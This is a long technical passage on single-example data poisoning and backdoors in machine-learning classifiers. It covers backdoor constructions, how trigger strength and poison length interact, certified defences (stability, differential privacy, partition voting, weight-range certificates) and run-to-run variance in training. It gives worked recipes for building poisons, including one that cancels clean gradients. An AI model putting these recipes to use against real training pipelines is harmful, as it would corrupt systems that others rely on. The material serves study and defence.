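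The same formula shows that lengthening the poison strengthens the backdoor only up to a point. The weight along u is Cr for a short poison and 1/r for a long one, so it peaks at r = 1/√C. Beyond that length, a smaller weight is enough to fit the poison, so a trigger of fixed size has less effect. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove a similar result for linear models in high dimensions when the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of the data. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, and averaged the results over 25 runs. With the test-time trigger held fixed, the attack success rate rose and then fell as they strengthened the trigger in the training images. Triggers worked best along directions in which the clean data vary little. Peinemann and colleagues avoid the decline by making the test-time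 trigger a multiple of the poison, so the two grow together.

If only one email in the training set contains a certain word, it affects that word's weight in much the same way as a poisoned email would, because the algebra doesn't depend on why the email was included.

### Why a long trigger needs a clean control

A trigger 150 times longer than any image may well change a classifier's prediction without any poisoning. In the worked example, the random direction u is independent of the clean weights but has some small cosine with them. If that cosine is above 1/150, a trigger of length 150 adds more to the clean model's score than any clean image can subtract, so the model predicts +1 for every triggered image. The chance of this is about 43%. The trigger is equally likely to make it predict −1 for every triggered image, and a longer trigger brings both chances closer to 50%.

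In this example, the poison raises the attacker's chance of complete success from about 43% to at least 98%. This effect is real but much smaller than the poisoned model's success rate alone suggests. An attacker who could query the finished clean model would often need no poison, because one query would usually reveal whether to add or subtract the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, make the same point with a model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. A trigger that points even slightly towards the attacker's class succeeds against the clean classifier if it is long enough. They say this case "is not a backdoor", and state their main results for triggers that the clean classifier doesn't respond to.

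If the clean training data have no component along the direction u, the penalty on large weights leaves the clean classifier with no weight along u. The clean classifier therefore does not respond to the trigger, and the trigger's whole effect on the poisoned classifier comes from the poison. Without such a penalty, random starting weights can persist along u, and clean networks trained with different seeds may respond differently to the same trigger.

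### From linear models to ReLU networks

The extension to networks has the same structure but needs more assumptions. The layers must be wide and have no bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. Their weights must start as random Gaussian values, and training may move each layer's weights only a limited distance from those values. Peinemann and colleagues also treat training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

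A wide random ReLU layer shortens its input by a factor of about √2 and changes angles in a predictable way. If two inputs meet at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between their outputs is roughly

cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

For perpendicular inputs this gives 0.32 after one layer, and applying it again gives 0.49 after two. The poison therefore doesn't stay nearly perpendicular to the clean data, and clean examples can oppose it much more strongly than in a linear model. But the poison's push on its own score still grows roughly with the square of its length, while the opposing push grows only in proportion to that length. If the poison is long enough, its own push is again the larger one, and its score keeps rising until it is close to the attacker's label.

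The missing bias terms matter when the attacker uses the trigger. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so for any positive α

score(x + αx_p) = α × score(x_p + x/α)

As α grows, x/α shrinks, and the triggered input becomes nearly a scaled-up copy of the poison. The attacker can calculate how large α must be from a local Lipschitz bound, a known limit on how fast the output changes near x_p. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance there, any α above LR/score(x_p) is enough.

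Ordinary networks do not closely match these conditions. The required width grows with 1/δ⁴, where δ is the error allowed when approximating lengths and angles. Setting δ to 0.1 contributes a factor of 10,000, while the networks in the experiments had layers of 64 to 2,048 units. Gradient flow also leaves out the practical limit on the learning rate. When gradient descent fits a linear model to a single example using half the squared error, training diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/r², which is about 0.00009 for r = 150.

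The limit on how far the weights move mostly rules out feature learning, in which a network's internal representation adapts to the data. Feature learning worked against the single feature collision, but it may help a backdoor. Seddik and Seddik solved a model with one trainable quadratic unit, where a fraction π of one class is poisoned. The trigger strength required scales as π^(−1/2) without feature learning and as π^(−1/4) with it. Poisoning a hundredth as many examples therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3 times as strong with it. Their neural networks on three image datasets also needed weaker triggers with feature learning, at every fraction tested. This is likely because the trigger is a new and useful feature for fitting the poisoned labels. These results are for poisoning a fraction of a large dataset and don't prove anything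 about a single example.

### Experiments on seven datasets

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, with ten random splits into training and test data for each.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd handwritten digit | 1,000 | ReLU network |
| CIFAR-10 | Vehicle or animal | 50,000 | ReLU network |
| Covertype | Odd- or even-numbered forest type | about 50,000 | ReLU network |
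| Spambase | Spam or legitimate email | about 2,000 | Linear classifier |
| Phishing | Phishing or legitimate website | about 5,000 | Linear classifier |
| Parkinsons | Severity of motor impairment | about 2,000 | Linear regression |
| Abalone | Age of a shellfish | about 2,000 | Linear regression |

With one poisoned example in the training data, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to every test input containing the trigger. Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, but dropped modestly in some cases. The networks had only fully connected layers, so the results don't show that the attack works on the convolutional networks people normally use for images.

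The poisons could be far shorter than the bounds require. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, they were no longer than the longest clean input. The trigger was also within that length on Spambase, but about four times that length on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not study whether a filter or a human inspector would notice the poison, but they acknowledge that an example as long as the bounds require would stand out.

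They also measured how clean models responded to the triggered inputs. The first version of the work gives figures for the two linear classifiers, using five random splits and a poison along the direction in which the data varied least:

| | Spambase | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean inputs, clean model | 82.89% | 92.47% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs, poisoned model | 81.81% | 92.37% |
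| Triggered inputs given the attacker's label, clean model | 18.33% | 0.02% |
| Triggered inputs given the attacker's label, poisoned model | 100% | 100% |

The 18.33% average has a standard deviation of 36.65 points over the five splits, which would result if one clean classifier assigned the attacker's label to about 92% of the triggered emails and the other four assigned it to almost none. In that one split, the backdoor would have seemed to work nearly as well without the poison.

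On Phishing, the trigger evidently pushed nearly all inputs into the class opposite the attacker's, since the clean classifiers put only 0.02% in the attacker's class. If they had ignored the trigger, ordinary errors alone would probably have put several percent there. The poison reversed the trigger's effect. The control therefore strengthens the case for a poisoning effect on Phishing and slightly weakens it on Spambase.

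### Room for a second rule

Earlier, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) showed when a backdoor is possible. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all where ordinary data never occur, to which a type of model can assign any labels while still labeling ordinary data correctly. They prove that a backdoor, as they define it, is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce.

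For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least d − s when the data occupy only s of the d dimensions. The unused direction above is an example of this spare capacity. If there are enough spare dimensions, a random direction also works as a trigger, because it lies mostly outside the subspace the data occupy.

Manoj and Blum's attacker needs many more poisoned examples. For a linear classifier, the number is on the order of (d + 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε, regardless of the size of the clean dataset, where ε is the share of triggered inputs the backdoor may miss and δ is the chance that the attack fails. With d = 784, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 79,000 examples, times an unspecified constant. One reason is that their guarantee covers any learner that minimises the number of training errors, whichever of the many possible solutions it picks. Peinemann and colleagues assume a particular loss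 with a penalty on large weights. For a linear classifier, this loss has only one minimiser, and a single example can determine the classifier's weight along a direction the clean data doesn't use.

The two results assume different attacks, which is why they seem to conflict when the data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity of certain linear classifiers is then zero, so no backdoor is possible, yet the bound on r covers such data too. Manoj and Blum require that triggered inputs stay within the region containing the data and that the poisoned classifier be able to remain perfect on ordinary data. Peinemann and colleagues let the trigger move an input far outside that region, and they accept some loss of accuracy.

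### An attacker who knows every example

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, gives the attacker complete knowledge of the clean data and gets far more control in return. In linear regression, one added example can make any chosen set of weights optimal. The attacker picks the weights α, adds up the gradients of the clean examples' losses at α, and calls the negative of that sum g. The poison has the input x = g and the label y = α·g − 1. With the loss ½(α·x − y)², its gradient at α is

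(α·x − y)x = (α·g − α·g + 1)g = g

This cancels the clean gradients exactly. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum.

Suppose 100 clean examples all have the input 1 and the label 0, so training on them gives a weight of 0. The attacker wants a weight of 5. At that weight the clean gradients add up to 500, so g = −500, and the poison has the input −500 and the label −2,501. The poison's input has to be 500 times as large as the clean inputs because it must offset all 100 clean examples.

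Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but it doesn't hold in general. The printed formula gives the right gradient only when α·g is zero, and no other formula works in every case. If the clean data pull strongly towards smaller weights, a single example has to pull just as strongly the other way. But an example pulls towards larger weights only if the model already classifies it correctly, and the gradient of such an example shrinks as its score grows. Its pull, measured as the dot product with α, can't exceed about 0.28.

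The attacker must know every clean example to calculate g. Peinemann and colleagues remove this requirement. They only need the poison's own score to reach 1, not control of the whole model, so a limit on how strongly the clean data can affect that score is enough.

Both constructions rely on long inputs, but real inputs often have a maximum size. Image pixels, for instance, usually run from 0 to 255. Hoang notes that limiting the inputs prevents one example from producing an arbitrary gradient. In linear regression the labels must be limited too, since the input −1 with the label −505 would cancel the same gradients in the example above. In classification the label can't be increased in this way. A limit on input length can also rule out the poison that Peinemann and colleagues' bound requires, but the attack may still work without the bound's guarantee. On three of their seven datasets,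 a poison no longer than the clean inputs was enough.

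## Guarantees that one example cannot change a prediction

Limiting the length of inputs can't rule out every one-example attack, because an attacker can still insert the target itself with a wrong label for the network to memorise. A guarantee against every insertion therefore needs a training procedure whose final classifier doesn't reliably memorise one arbitrary label. The known guarantees limit different things: the expected loss, the probability of an outcome, the number of votes that can change, or the range of the trained weights.

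### Stability limits the expected loss

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training algorithm ε-uniformly stable if the following holds for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every labelled test example z:

average over runs of (loss on z after training on S − loss on z after training on S′) ≤ ε

They proved such a bound for stochastic gradient descent by following paired runs. At each step the program draws one of the n examples. Usually it draws one that both datasets contain. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n the program draws the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than L, each run then moves by at most αL, where α is the learning rate, so the gap grows by at most 2αL. Adding this up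 over T steps, and using the fact that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

With a constant learning rate α and k passes through the data, this bound becomes 2L²αk. For L = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and ten passes, it is 0.2 regardless of the dataset's size. Adding a penalty of strength γ on large weights gives a different bound, 2L²/(γn), which doesn't grow with the length of training.

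The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the two runs can drift apart even on steps where they use the same example. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound if the loss stays between 0 and 1 and the learning rate at step t is at most c/t. The program is unlikely to draw the differing example during the first few large steps, and later steps are small. If β limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, then

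ε ≤ (1 + 1/βc)/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

With L = β = c = 1, 50,000 examples and ten passes, the bound is about 0.04. These constants were chosen for convenience and are not realistic. With L = 10, the bound rises to 0.4. The guarantee also requires the learning rate to fall to 0.001 within 1,000 steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this line of work to momentum, a common variant of the algorithm.

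Even a bound of 0.04 on the average change in loss may not stop one example from changing a particular prediction. Suppose a classifier gets the target wrong whenever its loss on the target exceeds 0.5. If the clean model's loss is always 0.1, the loss must rise by more than 0.4 to flip the prediction, which the bound allows in at most one pair of runs in ten. If the clean model's loss is always 0.49, a rise of just over 0.01 is enough, so the bound allows a flip in every pair.

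The definition covers every test example, including a copy of the poison, so training that memorises any label can't be stable with a small ε.

### Differential privacy limits probabilities

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but its definition also limits poisoning. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard form. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and every set S of possible trained models,

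Pr(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(B) is in S) + δ

Here, ε limits the factor by which one example can multiply a probability, and δ allows a small additional change. The ε in stability is a different quantity.

Let S be the set of models that put the target in the attacker's class. Let p be the probability of getting such a model without the poison, and q the probability with it. The definition gives q ≤ e^ε p + δ. It also applies to the models outside S with the two datasets swapped, so 1 − p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) + δ. Together these give

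q ≤ the smaller of e^ε p + δ and 1 − (1 − p − δ)/e^ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a poisoned example can raise a 1% chance of misclassification to at most about 2.7%. Other cases with δ = 0 work out as follows:

| Probability without the poison | Limit with ε = 0.1 | Limit with ε = 1 | Limit with ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 27.2% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 81.6% | 97.5% |

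At ε = 8, all three limits are above 99.9%, so the guarantee is useless for this purpose.

These limits apply to the distribution of models over training runs, so the one model a developer trains can still be among the 2.7%. The guarantee also does not mean that paired runs agree. Suppose a training procedure flips a coin to choose the target's class, and adding the poison reverses the meaning of heads and tails. Every paired comparison would then show a changed prediction. But the probability of each class would be 50% with or without the poison, so the procedure would be perfectly private with respect to this prediction.

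The randomness of ordinary training doesn't provide this protection. If inserting the mislabelled target raises the chance of the wrong prediction from 1% to 99%, then training can't satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε below ln 99, or about 4.6. Privacy audits that insert one example use the same reasoning to test a claimed guarantee. The usual private training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise. The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest effect one clipped gradient can have.

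### Voting limits the damage to one model

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a part using only that example's content. For images, the rule sums the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Each classifier trains on one part with a fixed seed and order, so the same part always produces the same classifier.

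An inserted example therefore enters only one part and can change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of three or more votes is always safe. A lead of two can become a tie, so it is safe only if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to another part. A lead of five votes is always safe against an alteration.

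This argument holds for any inserted example, even the target itself with a wrong label. However badly the example corrupts the classifier trained on it, that classifier has only one vote.

This method lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after a given number of insertions or deletions. The last column below gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

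| Dataset | Number of classifiers | Average accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

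With 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against one inserted training example must lie between 50% and 70.16%. Ordinary networks reach about 94% accuracy on the same images, but without a guarantee.

The guarantee lowers accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, and for about half of the test images, changing 392 labels could not change the prediction.

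Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried voting on a harder task, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.53% of the time, a vote of three models 35.92% and a vote of sixteen 18.29%. With three models, only a unanimous vote gives a lead of three. They cut total training time from 5.3 hours for the single model to 2.9 hours for sixteen by using narrower networks for the smaller parts, but predictions took several times longer.

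Voting can also help when there are more poisoned examples than its guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, each stamped with a large black square. The trigger worked on 70.27% of test images for the single model and on 22.51% for the vote of sixteen models, whose guarantee can never cover more than eight changes. A poisoned image doesn't always change the vote of the model trained on it, so the worst-case count can overstate the damage.

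*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers in a planned way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures an upper limit on how many poisoned examples any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

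### Bounding every set of weights that training could reach

Voting replaces the original classifier with a different and usually less accurate one. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses a single training run. Its program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, both starting at the weight's initial value. At each step, the program calculates the range of each example's gradient for any weights within the current limits. It then widens the limits to account for these ranges and the worst changes the attacker could make to the batch.

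After the last step, the limits enclose every set of weights that a permitted poisoning could produce. For a given test input, the program calculates the lowest possible score of the predicted class and the highest possible score of each other class. If the predicted class's lowest score is above all the others' highest scores, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the limits also enclose many sets of weights that no real dataset would produce.

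The method needs clipping to handle an arbitrary inserted example, because that example's gradient can be arbitrarily large. If training clips every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, replacing one example in a batch of b directly changes a weight's update by at most 2ακ/b, where α is the learning rate. The indirect effects are harder to bound, because uncertainty about the weights makes all later gradients uncertain too. The method also assumes that every batch may contain the full permitted number of poisoned examples. This makes the bound looser than necessary for a single poisoned example, which training uses only once per pass.

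The guarantee compares two training runs with the same seed and data order, where a poisoned example replaces a clean one in the second run. Differential privacy instead concerns the distribution over runs. A developer who changes the seed needs a new certificate.

In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the limits are when only one label changes. They trained a linear classifier with ten weights on 128 points, then retrained it with each label flipped in turn. They calculated the exact range of each weight by solving an optimisation problem that describes the whole training run. For every weight, one flip produced the lowest value in that range and another produced the highest. The widths of the ten exact ranges added up to 15.3, compared with 339.7 for the simple step-by-step limits. The exact calculation took 54 minutes and the simple one about two seconds.

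The simple limits are more useful with large batches, few passes and few trainable layers. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining until about 600 images per batch had wrong labels. A certificate for 600 changes also covers one change. The limits are much looser for deep networks and for tasks with many classes. On MNIST with changed labels, computing the limits took seconds and training 3,000 voting classifiers took about 20 hours, but voting gave the stronger guarantee in every comparison.

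*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's choices, the training steps and the test predictions into one optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the worst possible poisoning and a proof that no other is worse. So far this works only for very small problems. The researchers tested it on linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a task with 100 examples, the solver finished within its one-hour limit only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. In all these experiments, the earlier step-by-step methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

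### How few label changes can flip a linear classifier

Another approach is to find the minimum number of changes an attack needs, since an attack that needs at least two can't succeed with one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this minimum as the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier can fit all the labels and also give the target the attacker's class. In one case, changing two labels was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4.

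They proved that finding this minimum is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their program therefore computes upper and lower bounds on it. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target with the attacker's label, trains a classifier, and counts the original examples that this classifier gets wrong. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small groups, finds the exact minimum for each group, and adds up the results. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because any classifier for the whole dataset is also a candidate for each group.

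Four of their fifteen datasets show how much the results vary:

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256.26 | 100% |

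The last column shows the average chance that a classifier assigned the target to the attacker's class after Gupta and colleagues made the label changes and retrained. It is often far below 100% because the definition only requires that a suitable classifier exists, and training may produce a different one.

The lower bounds don't protect an ordinary trained classifier either. If no straight boundary separates the clean classes, every linear classifier makes some training errors, and the definition counts each error as a label that must change. Many of the 4,256 changes for the tweets are probably such errors. Ordinary training allows these errors, so changing a single label could flip a target near the boundary even when the minimum is in the thousands. A minimum of two or more rules out a one-label attack only if the trained classifier fits every label.

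### Why the one-poison proofs don't contradict these limits

Peinemann and colleagues' proof for linear classifiers relies on the poison's length. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, clipping gradients to length 1 would reduce the poison's push on its own score from 22,500 to 150 but leave the limit on the opposing push unchanged, so the proof would no longer work.

However, clipping doesn't stop a poison in a direction absent from the clean data. A poison of length 1 can succeed there, and its gradient is never longer than 1, so clipping at C = 1 doesn't change it. A reachable-weight certificate would correctly fail for an input with a long enough trigger, so the developer would also have to limit the size of test inputs to get a certificate.

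The stability bound for training with a weight penalty does not rule out this attack. The bound shrinks as 1/n when the penalty strength γ is fixed, but Peinemann and colleagues add up the training losses instead of averaging them. Dividing their objective by nC gives an average loss with γ = 1/(nC), so the penalty weakens as the dataset grows. The n then cancels, and the bound becomes 2CL². For C = 1 and inputs of norm at most 1, this is about 2, which is large enough to allow a flip because an input on the decision boundary has a loss of only 1. Their loss function also has a corner, so it doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness condition.

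Differential privacy rules out the proof's outcome, in which the poison raises the trigger's success rate from zero to 100%. Private training doesn't make the classifier resistant to the trigger, though, because its noise gives even clean models a random weight along the unused direction. A very long trigger would therefore produce the attacker's class in about half of clean runs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a poison could raise that to at most 82%.

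With partition voting, a poisoned example of any length can corrupt only one classifier. If the others ignore the trigger, their votes decide the outcome. But Wang and Feizi point out that this protection against backdoors assumes the trigger doesn't work without poisoning. A trigger that scatters the clean classifiers' votes can reduce the winning class's lead below three, and one corrupted vote may then be enough to change the prediction.

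## How much classifiers differ when the data stay the same

Most classifiers have none of these guarantees. If a prediction changes after someone adds a poisoned example to the training data, an investigator needs to know how often it would have changed without it. Several researchers have measured this by training the same network many times on the same data.

### Each source of randomness produces the full variation

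Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer network, 100 times on CIFAR-10, with 500 passes through the data each time. One source was cuDNN, a library of graphics-processor (GPU) routines whose results vary slightly from run to run. It has no seed, so they could only switch its randomness on or off, and switching it off slows the routines by about 15%.

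| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The networks were about 90% accurate, and any two of them disagreed on roughly one test image in ten. The variances from the four sources of randomness don't simply add up. If they did, varying all four would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. In a test of a single operation, GPU randomness changed the output by only 0.003%, but over a whole training run it caused as much disagreement as completely new starting weights.

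In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan found that varying only the starting weights produced nearly all the variation in long training runs, but not in short ones. After four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 when data order and augmentation varied too. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether starting weights or data order matters more. In long runs, neither may matter much more than the other, since either can produce all the variation on its own.

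### Accuracy hides changes in single predictions

Jordan also trained a small ResNet 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To find out whether lucky seeds produce better networks, he split the 10,000 test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second.

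The spread in accuracy behaves almost as if each test image were a separate biased coin. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess measures how much the networks differ in quality, meaning their error rate on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source. Jordan's estimate is

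variance in quality = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance predicted from independent errors)

which gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points. After only four passes it was 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks do differ in quality.

ImageNet networks were equally consistent on ordinary photographs, where their quality had a standard deviation of 0.034 points, but on a collection of sketches the standard deviation was 0.257 points. Like the sketches, images with a trigger are unlike the training data, so their classification may vary more between clean runs than ordinary test accuracy suggests.

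Even when overall accuracy barely changes between training runs, the prediction for a single image can vary. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified a particular test image correctly. In about 46% of randomly chosen pairs of those networks, one would classify it correctly and the other would not (2 × 0.362 × 0.638). If an attacker chose that image as the target, comparing one clean network with one poisoned network would often show a change even if the poison did nothing.

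Networks classify most images much more consistently, and the average disagreement between two networks is often close to their error rate. This follows from class-wise calibration, which holds approximately in practice. It means, for example, that of the images that 30–40% of networks call cats, about 30–40% really are cats. With two classes, suppose a share q of networks calls an image positive. Two networks then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Under calibration, the image really is positive with probability q, so a single network is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, the error rate was 10.0% and the disagreement 10.7% on CIFAR-10. The match was worse on ImageNet, where the error rate was 28.1% and the disagreement 20.7%.

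### Comparing boundaries between images

Counting disagreements on test images compares networks' decision boundaries only where there are images. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) takes this approach, defining boundary variability as the probability that two trained networks disagree on an input drawn from the data. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) also compared networks on inputs between images.

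They picked three random training images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and laid a flat plane through them. One direction in the plane is v = x₂ − x₁, and the other, w, is the part of x₃ − x₁ perpendicular to v. Every point

x₁ + av + bw

is itself an image, a weighted blend of the three originals. The point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure. Somepalli and colleagues ran the network on 2,500 points in a region reaching slightly beyond the three images, and coloured each point by its predicted class. The boundary runs wherever the colour changes. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which two networks predict the same class, averaged over 500 such planes.

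They chose planes through real images because the behavior of networks far from the data is uninteresting. On planes through images with shuffled pixels, a few classes filled large uniform regions. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives almost the same output for nearly all images made of random pixels.

The scores below come from five runs per architecture on CIFAR-10, trained with stochastic gradient descent:

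| Architecture | Same prediction on the planes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19, an older convolutional network | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks disagreed on about 16% of the points between images. The ResNet-18 networks that Summers and Dinneen trained had similar accuracy and disagreed on only 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. The training procedures differed, but the gap suggests that the decision boundary is considerably less reproducible between images than at the images themselves.

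Network width also matters. When Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, networks just wide enough to fit the data split the planes into many small regions, which changed from run to run. The mislabelled images were barely inside the regions for their false labels. In a ResNet-18 of standard width, the boundaries were smoother and the mislabelled images they plotted were in the middle of their regions. A wrong label can therefore affect nearby inputs quite differently in two networks that have both memorised it.

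An average over random planes is a poor test for a targeted poison, because a plane through three random images will almost never cross a small region around the target. Two clean networks also already disagree on a sixth of the points. A plane through the target and the poisoned image would be more useful, if the investigator also plots it for several clean networks.

### Changing one weight is enough

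To explain why such different sources had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They trained ResNet-14 with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. Over 100 runs that each changed a different weight, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% for runs with entirely new seeds.

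Jordan repeated the test by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, and networks with different seeds on 5.19%. In short runs, changing one weight caused less disagreement (7.0–7.5%) than changing the seed (about 8.5%). He saw a similar effect when he varied only the first batch of data or only the numerical precision of the first step.

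Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training such a change matters. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly perturbed the copy's weights. Both networks then trained to the end with identical batches, augmentation and arithmetic. To measure how far they had diverged, the researchers mixed the two sets of final weights, θ and θ′, in varying proportions and calculated the loss barrier, the largest value of

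L(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aL(θ) − (1 − a)L(θ′)

for a between 0 and 1, where L is the training loss. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks ended in the same valley of the loss.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, perturbing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. Perturbations of the same size had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other didn't lower the barriers, so the two networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order.

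Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let a source of randomness vary. The final spread in accuracy was almost as large as if that source had varied from the start. This seems to contradict the early window, but their randomness continued for the remaining 450 passes, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The two studies also used different measures. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples, so the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee the same prediction for a target.

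A poisoned example combines the two cases because it first appears during the first pass and returns on every later one. In a run of 100 passes, the first 0.5% of training is half of the first pass, so the example has an even chance of appearing in that period.

### What a fixed seed leaves uncontrolled

Suppose an investigator fixes every seed, makes the arithmetic deterministic, and trains once with the poisoned example and once with a benign example in its place. The two runs are identical until the batch that contains the differing example. After that their weights differ, and the difference can grow just as it does after a one-bit change. If the target's prediction changes, fixing the seeds doesn't show whether the poison's content was responsible or whether almost any disturbance would have changed that prediction.

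Adding an example without removing one can disturb training even more. Even with the same seed, a program may shuffle 50,001 examples into a completely different order than it would 50,000. Replacing an old example with the new one avoids this problem.

The figures from Summers and Dinneen give a rough idea of how much noise pairing removes. Let p be the probability that a run assigns a given target to a given class, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two paired runs. Two unpaired runs disagree about that assignment with probability 2p(1 − p), and two paired runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing the disagreement after a one-bit change by the disagreement between new seeds therefore gives an estimate of 1 − ρ, the share of the noise left after pairing.

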